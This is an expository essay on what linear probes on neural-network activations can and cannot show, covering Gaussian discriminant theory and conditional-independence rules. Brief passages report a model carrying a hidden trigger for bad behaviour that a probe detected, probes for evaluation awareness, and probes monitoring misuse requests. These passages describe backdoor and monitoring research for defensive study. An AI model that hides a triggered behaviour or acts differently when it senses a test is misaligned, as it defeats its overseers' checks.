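# How distributional assumptions change what linear probes can conclude about model representations

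## What a linear probe measures and what is concluded from it

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to see whether it can predict a concept from them, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the harmful intent behind a request. Probing is one of the least compute-intensive methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A probe yields a score, such as 92 per cent correct, from which researchers usually want to conclude that the network represents the concept, does not represent it, or represents it in a certain place or along a certain direction. Whether these conclusions follow depends on how the internal numbers are distributed, which the score alone does not show.

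### Activations, training and scoring

Most neural networks work in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for one input is the activation vector x, which has d coordinates. In a large language model, d is often in the thousands, and each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector. The coordinates are unlabeled, and few of them represent a concept on their own. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that networks spread one concept over many coordinates and use one coordinate for several concepts.

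Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a film review is positive. She collects reviews with known labels (Z = 1 for positive, Z = 0 for negative), runs each through the model, and saves x at a chosen layer. The model itself stays as it was. She then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that

p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for positive reviews and near 0 for negative ones. Here w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right label. For a numerical target, such as the latitude of a city, she drops σ and fits the weighted sum directly.

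The score comes from examples that the probe did not train on. For a classifier, the score is usually accuracy. For a numerical target, it is usually R², the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for. Either score needs a baseline for comparison. If nine reviews in ten are positive, always guessing "positive" is right 90 per cent of the time.

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the deepest point measured. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers on brain scans in which each measured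 point averages hundreds of thousands of neurons.

In the ResNet, probes on later layers did much better than probes on earlier ones, even though a later layer computes its activations from an earlier one and so cannot contain any information about the label that the earlier layer lacked. Alain and Bengio explained this by how conveniently the information is laid out, rather than by how much of it there is. A linear probe measures this convenience, that is, whether one weighted sum is enough to extract the information.

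Probes are now used in products as well as research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The best probes in the paper, which were not purely linear, performed as well as a separate language model reading the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In research, linear probing underpins work on the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

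### Why researchers prefer simple probes

A linear probe can separate activations only with a flat boundary. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can use a curved boundary and will often score a little higher. The argument for using a linear probe is that its success is better evidence about the model than an MLP's success.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed that if activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To quantify this, they paired a real task with a nonsense one, which they call a control task. The real task was to label English words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had the same random label everywhere it occurred, so a probe could do well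 only by memorising each word's label.

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the nonsense task, while an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising nonsense labels, although the linear probe memorised many of them too. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

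In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models always produce the same output scores through a final linear step, then under mild conditions their activations just before that step differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift). A property that a probe can extract from one model should then be just as extractable from the other. If the family of probes must also have a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify, and linear probes are the degree-1 case. This supports simple probes without singling out linear ones. On a task that required combining two tokens, Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points on a standard measure of ranking quality.

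A reasonable counterargument is that networks are nonlinear, so they may well store some things nonlinearly, especially in layers far from the output. Davies and Khakzar report this argument, then take it to an extreme where I find it hard to defend.

Engineers can build a captioning system by attaching a language model to a frozen image encoder and training the language model to describe pictures. The language model is formally a probe on the encoder, but its fluent captions are not evidence that the encoder can write.

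The preference for simple probes therefore applies to claims about the model's own representation, but not to detection, where only the score matters. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear readout with a small recurrent network that keeps track of the conversation so far.

### Independence, conditional independence and covariance

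Two quantities U and V are independent, written U ⊥ V, when knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given T, written U ⊥ V | T, when they are independent among inputs that share the same value of T, so V gives no information about U beyond what T already gives. Their covariance, Cov(U, V) = E[UV] − E[U]E[V], where E denotes the average, measures only linear association.

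Suppose a model reads 100 invented film reviews. For each review, Z = 1 if the review is positive, W = 1 if it contains the word "great", and x is a single activation coordinate that is either 1 or 0.

| Reviews | Z = 1, x = 1 | Z = 1, x = 0 | Z = 0, x = 1 | Z = 0, x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "great" (W = 1) | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Without "great" (W = 0) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

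Half of the reviews are positive and x is 1 in half of them, so if the two were independent, the first column would contain 25 reviews. It contains 34. The covariance is 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, and a probe that predicts "positive" whenever x = 1 is right for 68 of the 100 reviews. Among the 50 reviews with "great", 40 are positive and 40 have x = 1, so under independence the first column would contain 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 reviews, which matches the count. The counts in the row without "great" also match independence. So x and Z are dependent, but Z ⊥ x | W. The coordinate predicts the sentiment only because it tracks the word, which is correlated with the sentiment.

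Independence implies zero covariance, but not the other way around. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is 1 when x is nonzero and 0 otherwise, then x determines Z completely. Yet their covariance is zero, and no linear predictor of Z from x beats a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness.

### Three kinds of distribution

The shared-covariance Gaussian model assumes that activations x within each class z follow a normal distribution with mean μ_z and a covariance matrix Σ that is the same for every class. Σ contains the covariances between all pairs of coordinates, and together with the means it fully determines the distribution within each class. If the classes are positive and negative reviews, a scatter plot of two coordinates would show two oval clouds of points with the same size, shape and tilt but different centres.

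Discrete activations take only a few values. If two coordinates can each be on or off, every input is at one of the four corners of a square, and the distribution is the proportion of inputs at each corner. These proportions can be anything that adds up to one. A straight line can separate one corner from the other three, but it cannot put two diagonally opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other side.

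Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a page 120 degrees apart, illustrate the sparse case. Each arrow stands for one feature, say "mentions a bridge", "is in French" and "contains code". The activation vector is the sum of the arrows of the active features, or x = Af, where f lists the values of the m features and the columns of A are the arrows. Three features share two dimensions, so the arrows cannot all be at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as few features are active at once. An input with at most k active features is called k-sparse.

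When only "bridge" is active, at strength 1, measuring x along the three arrows gives 1 for "bridge" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, whose true value is 0. This error is called interference, and a threshold at zero still classifies all three features correctly. When all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel, and x is the same as if none were active. So even when x is a linear sum of features, those features may not be linearly readable from it, depending on how sparse they are.

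### From a score to a conclusion

Showing that a model's activations contain a concept does not show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can recover and what affects the output in image models that count objects. Probes recovered the count well from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In middle layers, the replacement did change the answer, although probes recovered little there. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, likewise found that the weights of a truth probe did not by themselves identify the features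 that drive a language model's behaviour. Testing whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on the model, but a researcher can misjudge what the activations contain well before that stage.

A raw score describes one probe at one layer on one set of inputs. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some W and b keep the average error of Wx + b below a stated tolerance over a stated distribution of inputs. Every conclusion beyond the score needs an assumption about the distribution, because it concerns either unsampled inputs or kinds of dependence that a weighted sum cannot detect. Researchers commonly draw six such conclusions.

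1. The concept is present, because the probe succeeded. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) infers in this way that models internally represent the difference between a test and real use. The score does show that the activations predict the label on those inputs, though perhaps only through a correlate like the word "great". It does not show that the model learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained network. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

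2. The concept is absent, because the probe failed. Barez and colleagues list this among the inappropriate uses of probing, and a model trained on the board game Othello shows why. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99. A stone's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but no single weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

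3. The concept is absent from a set of components, because each one failed alone. A researcher probes a dozen parts of a layer separately, finds nothing, and rules out the whole dozen. This assumes that parts which are uninformative singly stay uninformative together.

4. The concept is not needed in one place, because another place has it. If a probe on components X and Y together does no better than a probe on Y alone, the researcher writes off X as redundant, which amounts to Z ⊥ X | Y. When X and Y hold copies of the same information, the same test also writes off Y.

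5. The probe's direction is the concept's direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats the weight vectors of separate probes as geometric objects and compares them to learn how moral concepts relate. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. If two coordinates are always equal, putting all the weight on one, all on the other, or half on each produces identical predictions.

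6. The probe will work on new data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones. A happier case, which Barez and colleagues describe, is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They built a detector from simple yes-or-no exchanges about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no example of the trigger, and it separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Their explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That is good luck for the detector, and it also means that the detector's success is weak evidence for its particular direction.

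## What follows when activations are Gaussian

If variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so a tool that detects only covariance can still detect any dependence between them. This does not hold for variables in general. As an earlier example showed, one variable can completely determine another and still have zero covariance with it.

### Zero covariance and independence

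Variables are jointly normal when every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their joint density then depends only on their means and covariances. If U and V have mean zero and Cov(U, V) = 0, the density is proportional to

exp(−u² / (2 Var U)) × exp(−v² / (2 Var V)),

which is a function of u alone times a function of v alone. A density that factors in this way makes the variables independent, so U ⊥ V.

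Two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. Let U be normal with mean zero, and let V be U or −U, decided by a fair coin toss. V is then also normal and has zero covariance with U, but it always has the same magnitude as U. The sum U + V is exactly zero half the time, which is impossible for a normal variable, so the pair is not jointly normal.

When two variables U and V are jointly normal, the best prediction of U from V is linear. Let β = Cov(U, V) / Var V, and let R = U − βV be the residual. Then Cov(R, V) = Cov(U, V) − β Var V = 0. Since R and V are weighted sums of U and V, they are also jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. V therefore carries no information about R, and no nonlinear function of V can predict U better than the linear one. If a numerical concept such as latitude were jointly normal with the activations, a linear regression probe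 would extract everything the activations contain about it, and a true R² of zero would establish that the concept and the activations are independent.

Conditional independence follows from the same subtraction. Take a third variable T and remove from both U and V whatever T predicts linearly. The remainders are independent of T, and their covariance is

Cov(U, V) − Cov(U, T) Cov(V, T) / Var T.

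Rescaling this quantity to lie between −1 and 1 gives the partial correlation of U and V given T. Once T is known, U and V vary only through the remainders, so U ⊥ V | T exactly when the partial correlation is zero. Drton and Sullivant, in *Algebraic Statistical Models*, generalize this condition to any number of conditioning variables. A particular determinant, built from entries of the covariance matrix, must equal zero, whatever the means are.

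### The model for a yes/no label

A 0/1 label is not normally distributed, so it cannot be jointly normal with the activations, and the results above do not apply directly to a classifier. Probing for such a label instead requires the shared-covariance Gaussian model, in which the activations within each class are Gaussian, with class means μ₁ and μ₀ and a common covariance matrix Σ.

Let π be the proportion of inputs with Z = 1, and assume for now that Σ has an inverse. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label, the logarithm of P(Z = 1 | x) / P(Z = 0 | x), as

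log(π / (1 − π)) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Each of the last two terms contains a squared distance from x to a class mean, measured relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Multiplied out, both contain ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, but with opposite signs, so the quadratic parts cancel. What remains is

w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where b collects the terms without x. Converting log-odds to a probability gives p = σ(w·x + b), which is precisely the formula of the logistic probe. Under this model, then, the linear form is no simplification.

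Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which dates to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936, estimates the means and Σ from data and inserts them into the formula for w. Interpretability researchers use it under several names. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposes a "mass-mean probe" that uses the difference between the class means, and its covariance-corrected version is equivalent to LDA. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies the same formula to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B to study how models rank instructions. The probe's score peaked at 0.97, 17 points above a baseline that used only surface features of the input.

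### The best possible accuracy

Within each class, the score w·x is normal with variance wᵀΣw. Substituting the formula for w turns this variance into

δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

and the gap between the two classes' average scores is also δ². The averages are therefore δ standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, the best cut-off lies halfway between them, and the probe is right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states the same result as a minimum error of Φ(−δ/2).

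Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The label raises the mean of the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second alone. The first coordinate alone gives δ = 1 and an accuracy of Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The second alone gives 50 per cent. Together they give w = (2.78, −2.22) and δ = 1.67, for an accuracy of 80 per cent. The second coordinate improves accuracy, even though it contains no information about the label on its own, because it shares most of the first coordinate's noise and its negative weight subtracts that noise.

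No nonlinear probe can do better than the best linear probe under this Gaussian model. Hai and Li (2026) prove this in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* for the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The best linear probe reaches the highest AUC possible for any classifier, Φ(δ/√2), which is 88 per cent in the example. If a nonlinear probe clearly beats a well-fitted linear one, that is therefore evidence against the Gaussian model. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) recounts an argument that some apparent gains from nonlinear probes come from poor estimates of Σ, and that LDA with a better estimate recovers much of the difference.

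If μ₁ = μ₀, the classes also share a covariance and therefore have the same distribution, so x ⊥ Z. Linear guardedness generally means only that the class means are equal, but here it is equivalent to full independence. If the means differ, δ is positive and the best linear probe beats chance. Under this model, a researcher can therefore infer from a linear probe's failure that the concept is absent.

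That inference assumes unlimited data. With 50 held-out examples of each class, an uninformative probe's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058 around 0.5, according to the formula that Hai and Li use. An observed AUC of 0.55 would then be compatible with either no information or a modest amount.

### Combining results from two coordinates

Call the two coordinates X and Y. Let d_X and d_Y be the differences between their class means, v_X and v_Y their variances within a class, and c their covariance within a class. Z ⊥ X holds when the mean of X is the same in both classes. Z ⊥ X | Y holds when the log-odds do not change with X once Y is known, which means that the weight of X in w is zero. Writing out the inverse of Σ gives that weight as

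w_X = (v_Y d_X − c d_Y) / (v_X v_Y − c²).

Each independence is then a simple equation.

| Independence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Z ⊥ X | d_X = 0 |
| Z ⊥ Y | d_Y = 0 |
| Z ⊥ X given Y | v_Y d_X = c d_Y |
| Z ⊥ Y given X | v_X d_Y = c d_X |
| Z ⊥ (X, Y) | d_X = 0 and d_Y = 0 |

Composition is the rule that if the label is independent of X and of Y separately, it is independent of the pair. Under the Gaussian assumption, the rule holds because the two separate conditions together are equivalent to independence from the pair. So a researcher who finds no information about the label in any of a dozen components can rule out all twelve together. But if one component is informative, she can't discard another just because it is uninformative on its own. In the worked example, doing so would have lowered accuracy by 11 points.

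Intersection is the rule that if the label is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then it is independent of X and Y together. If X adds no information about the label beyond Y, and Y adds none beyond X, both weights are zero, so w = 0. Since w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), multiplying by Σ gives μ₁ − μ₀ = Σw = 0. The class means are therefore equal, which makes the label independent of the pair.

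To prove weak transitivity, suppose Z ⊥ X both unconditionally and given Y. Then d_X = 0 and v_Y d_X = c d_Y, so c d_Y = 0. If d_Y = 0, then Y is independent of the label. If c = 0, then X has the same distribution whatever the values of Y and Z, so Y is independent of X. The worked example illustrates the contrapositive. Its first coordinate depends on both the label and the second coordinate, and the second coordinate is independent of the label, so the second must be informative about the label once the first is known.

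The label can also be the third variable in this rule. Suppose that X ⊥ Y holds both unconditionally and given the label Z. Independence given Z makes c = 0. The covariance of X and Y over all inputs is c + π(1 − π) d_X d_Y, which must also be zero because X and Y are unconditionally independent, so d_X or d_Y must be zero. The same equations prove composition and intersection when a coordinate takes the place of the label.

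Sadeghi and Soo (2021), in *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning*, list all three rules among the properties of jointly normal variables with an invertible covariance matrix. The label is not normal, so the case that includes it needs its own proof, but the algebra is nearly the same. Boege (2022), in *Algebra in probabilistic reasoning*, derives weak transitivity for three normal variables, and that proof also ends by showing that the product of two numbers must be zero. Discrete variables can break all three rules, although *Graphical Markov models, unifying results and their interpretation* (2015) notes that this requires very special parameter values.

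Composition and intersection still hold when X and Y are blocks of many coordinates, because the proofs depend only on whether every mean difference, or every weight, is zero. Weak transitivity can fail for blocks. For example, Y might consist of one coordinate that shifts with the label and another, unrelated to the first, that correlates with X. Then the label is independent of X whether or not we condition on Y, yet Y depends on both. *Sequences of regressions and their independences* (2011) credits an early Gaussian counterexample to Cox and Wermuth (1993).

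### When the class covariances differ

If the classes have different covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, the quadratic terms in the log-odds no longer cancel. They leave ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, so the best boundary is a curve such as an ellipse or a hyperbola.

Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian in each class, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5 when Z = 1 and −0.5 when Z = 0. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so neither carries any information about the label on its own. With balanced classes, the log-odds given both coordinates are (4/3)XY. The best rule guesses Z = 1 when X and Y have the same sign, and it is right two-thirds of the time. A logistic probe trained on enough data would give both coordinates a weight of zero. So composition can fail, and equal means do not imply independence, even when both classes are exactly Gaussian.

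### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

A class's covariance matrix is singular (has no inverse) when some weighted sum of the coordinates is constant within that class. The simplest case is a pair of copies, Y = X. Z ⊥ X | Y and Z ⊥ Y | X then both hold, even if the copies reveal a lot about the label Z, so Intersection fails. Composition still holds, because equal means and equal covariances still give identical distributions. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*, likewise reports that Composition holds and Intersection can fail for jointly normal variables with a singular covariance matrix.

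In practice Σ has to be estimated, and the estimate can be singular even when the true matrix is not. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) worked with activation vectors of several thousand dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, which always gives a singular estimate. They replaced Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A small λ keeps most of the covariance correction, while a very large λ removes it, so the probe's direction becomes the difference between the class means. Under the shared-covariance model, a logistic probe also estimates the LDA direction, but with so few examples many directions can separate the training data perfectly. As the penalty on large weights is relaxed, the fitted probe approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which may differ from the LDA direction.

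The problem remains even when there are more examples than dimensions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* cites a classical result that, when every direction has a true variance of 1, the estimated variances along the principal directions range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. With four examples per dimension, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting the estimated covariance matrix then exaggerates the directions whose variance was underestimated, by a factor of up to four.

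Such errors can make a concept seem present when it isn't. Hai and Li simulated 300 examples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes, and the usual estimate of δ was 3.24. The accuracy formula would convert this to a predicted accuracy of 95 per cent. Estimating the mean difference separately on two halves of the data, so that the noise in one half could not reinforce itself, lowered the estimate to 0.50.

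### When a class is a mixture

Inputs in the same class usually differ in ways that affect the activations. For example, positive reviews may be in English or French. If x is normal within each combination of sentiment and language, its distribution over all positive reviews is a mixture of two normal distributions, which is not normal unless the two are identical.

A linear probe can still rank examples optimally when each class is a mixture. Hai and Li consider texts of which only a fraction α contain a marker of the demographic group that the probe is meant to detect. The remaining texts have activations centred halfway between the two groups and carry no information about the label. The log-odds are then no longer linear in x, but they always increase with w·x, so the linear score ranks examples as well as any classifier could. The best attainable AUC does fall as markers become rarer.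 For well-separated groups it is close to ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which is 1 when every text has a marker but about 0.76 when three in ten do. If the neutral texts are not centred at the midpoint, a nonlinear probe may do slightly better.

In other cases mixing makes a linear probe almost useless. Suppose a single coordinate averages 0 for negative English reviews, 1 for positive English ones, 6 for negative French ones and 7 for positive French ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. If all four groups are equally common, the negative and positive classes have means of 3 and 4 and the same variance. A cut halfway between these means, at 3.5, separates the languages but classifies sentiment correctly only half the time. Using a separate cut for each language would raise the accuracy to 98 per cent.

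The weak results of linear probes for "black" and "white" stones in the Othello model fit this pattern. In a simplified version, suppose X averages 2 for stones of the player to move and −2 for the opponent's, and Y averages 2 when black is to move and −2 when white is, with independent normal noise of variance 1 added to each. Black stones then form two groups, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and white stones form two more, centred at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). All four groups are normal with the same covariance matrix. If they are equally common, both colours have mean (0, 0) and a linear probe for colour finds nothing, although the sign of XY gives the right colour 96 per cent of the time.

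When the researcher uses only positions with black to move, the activations for each colour follow a single normal distribution, the shared-covariance model holds exactly, and a linear probe for colour reaches 98 per cent accuracy. But to split the data this way, she must already know that whose turn it is matters. For most concepts in a language model, nobody has a complete list of the other concepts that split each class into separate groups.

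## Combining separate probe results: two rules that fail for discrete variables

Some rules for combining probe results remain valid without the Gaussian assumption, but composition and intersection can fail, even when the variables are single bits. A researcher uses composition when she probes a dozen components, finds nothing in any of them and rules out all twelve together. She uses intersection when she finds that each of two layers adds nothing to the other and concludes that neither matters. Both rules hold under the shared-covariance Gaussian model if the covariance matrix is invertible.

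### Rules that hold for every distribution

The mutual information I(U; V) is the average number of bits by which learning V reduces the uncertainty about U, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when U ⊥ V. I(U; V | T) is the same quantity once T is known, and it is zero exactly when U ⊥ V | T. The information that two components X and Y carry about a label Z adds up in either order:

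I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y).

No term can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when both terms of either sum are zero. The first three rules in the table follow from this.

| Rule | Premise | Conclusion | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Z ⊥ (X, Y) | Z ⊥ X | every distribution |
| Weak union | Z ⊥ (X, Y) | Z ⊥ X given Y | every distribution |
| Contraction | Z ⊥ X, and Z ⊥ Y given X | Z ⊥ (X, Y) | every distribution |
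| Composition | Z ⊥ X, and Z ⊥ Y | Z ⊥ (X, Y) | some distributions |
| Intersection | Z ⊥ X given Y, and Z ⊥ Y given X | Z ⊥ (X, Y) | some distributions |

Statisticians call the first three, together with the symmetry of independence, the semigraphoid rules. Boege traces them to work by Philip Dawid around 1980. Composition is the converse of decomposition, and intersection is the converse of weak union. The premises of composition make I(Z; X) and I(Z; Y) zero but allow the conditional terms to be nonzero. The premises of intersection make the conditional terms zero but allow I(Z; X) and I(Z; Y) to be nonzero.

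### Independence as a set of equations

To find out which distributions break a rule, mathematicians turn the rule into algebra. Kahle, Rauh and Sullivant (2017), in *Algebraic Aspects of Conditional Independence and Graphical Models*, start from the fact that two discrete variables are independent exactly when the rows of their probability table are proportional. For two bits, this means

p₁₁ p₀₀ − p₁₀ p₀₁ = 0.

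In the film reviews from the first section, the four counts among reviews with "great" were 32, 8, 8 and 2, and 32 × 2 − 8 × 8 = 0. Among those without it, 2 × 32 − 8 × 8 = 0 as well. Over all 100 reviews, 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900, so the activation and the sentiment are dependent. Conditional independence gives one such set of equations for each value of the conditioning variable.

Several independence statements give a system of polynomial equations. The conditional independence ideal is the set of all polynomials built from these equations by adding them and multiplying them by other polynomials. Software such as Macaulay2 can split the solution set into pieces that do not split any further. For example, the solution set of ab = 0 and ac = 0 in three-dimensional space splits into the plane where a = 0 and the line where b and c are both 0. To check a rule, a mathematician splits the solution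 set of its premises and tests whether every piece that contains probability distributions satisfies the conclusion.

For contraction with three bits, Kahle and colleagues obtain three pieces. One is the conclusion itself. On each of the other two, certain sums of two probabilities must be zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so both probabilities in each sum are zero, and one value of the conditioning variable never occurs. The distributions that remain still satisfy the conclusion, so the rule holds.

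### Composition and exclusive-or

"Good" and "not bad" are praise, and "bad" and "not good" are criticism. Suppose each of these four phrases occurs in a quarter of a set of reviews. One neuron, X, is on when the adjective is "good", and another, Y, is on when "not" precedes the adjective. The review is positive (Z = 1) when exactly one of the two neurons is on, so Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, written Z = X xor Y.

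Half of the reviews with "good" and half of those with "bad" are positive, so I(Z; X) = 0. Half of the reviews with "not" and half of those without it are positive, so I(Z; Y) = 0. Together the neurons determine the sentiment, so I(Z; X, Y) = 1 bit, which is the largest possible failure of composition for a yes/no label.

Replacing the two separate linear probes with one trained on both neurons would not help. The label has zero covariance with each neuron, so a logistic probe with enough data gives both a weight of zero and is right half the time. A line that cuts off one corner of the square would classify 75 per cent of the reviews correctly, but minimising cross-entropy does not produce that line. A probe that also receives the product XY is always right, because Z = X + Y − 2XY.

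Boege generalises the effect from bits to sums in which the values wrap around, as on a clock. Suppose a model reads phrases like "five days after Tuesday", with every combination of weekday and number of days from 0 to 6 equally common. Neither the starting day nor the number of days alone carries any information about the resulting day, but together they determine it and provide log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits. With more components, checking them two at a time can also miss the information. If Z records whether an odd number of twelve independent fair bits are on, any eleven of the bits carry no information about Z.

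Exact exclusive-or makes four of the eight combinations of Z, X and Y impossible, but a family of distributions in Boege's paper shows that the failure can occur without impossible combinations. Here is one member of the family, as counts for 16 inputs.

| | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Every combination of X, Y and Z values occurs. Half of the inputs have Z = 1 whatever the value of X, and the same is true for Y. But guessing Z = 1 when the two neurons differ and Z = 0 when they match is right for 10 of the 16 inputs, and the pair carries about 0.05 bits of information about the label. In the general version, Boege moves a small probability ε instead of the table's 1/16, and the information is about 8ε² nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It shrinks quickly as the distribution approaches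 independence, but is positive for every ε above zero.

So requiring that more combinations be possible cannot make composition hold. Splitting the equations' solution set into pieces doesn't help either. Boege reports a proof by George Kirkup that only one piece contains any probability distributions, so that piece includes both distributions that obey the rule and distributions that break it. One condition in the paper does make composition hold, by limiting which combinations can occur. But if the premises of composition also hold, that condition forces the label to be constant, which makes it useless for probing.

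Failures of composition can matter even though a label is exactly independent of each of two components only at special parameter values. Five numbers describe all the distributions of three bits in which Z is independent of X and of Y, and composition holds only when those numbers satisfy a further equation. So when both components are uninformative, joint independence is an additional coincidence unless there is a reason for it, such as the concept being absent.

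Boege does not discuss probes, so the consequences for probing are an inference from the mathematics. A group of neurons, heads or layers can carry a concept even if no single member does. Separate null results therefore show only that no member carries the concept alone, provided that the probes could have detected any dependence. To rule out the group, a researcher has to probe its members jointly, with a probe that can use products of coordinates. By decomposition, if the group truly carries no information about the concept, neither does any smaller group inside it.

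A success is harder to interpret because the probe itself may have computed the exclusive-or, as in Hewitt and Liang's objection to flexible probes. In the film example, the model might store the adjective and the negation without ever combining them. The joint probe would show that the activations determine the sentiment, but not that the model has computed it.

### When separate failures do combine

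One sufficient condition is that the components are independent given the label, X ⊥ Y | Z. This follows from the semigraphoid rules. Together with X ⊥ Z, the condition gives X ⊥ (Y, Z) by contraction, and then X ⊥ Z | Y by weak union. Since Z ⊥ Y as well, contraction again gives Z ⊥ (X, Y). Boege describes such a Z as a common cause of X and Y. The film reviews violate the condition because, among positive reviews, knowing the adjective reveals whether there is a "not". I expect violations to be common in trained networks, because components computed from the same text share a lot of information besides any one label.

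A more general condition uses the interaction information,

I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | Y).

If the interaction information is zero or positive, composition holds. Since I(Z; X) = 0, I(Z; X | Y) cannot be positive, so it must be zero. I(Z; Y) is also zero, so the joint information I(Z; X, Y) is zero. For exclusive-or, the interaction information is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The condition is mainly useful for understanding why composition fails, because checking it requires an estimate of the conditional information, from which the researcher could get the joint information directly.

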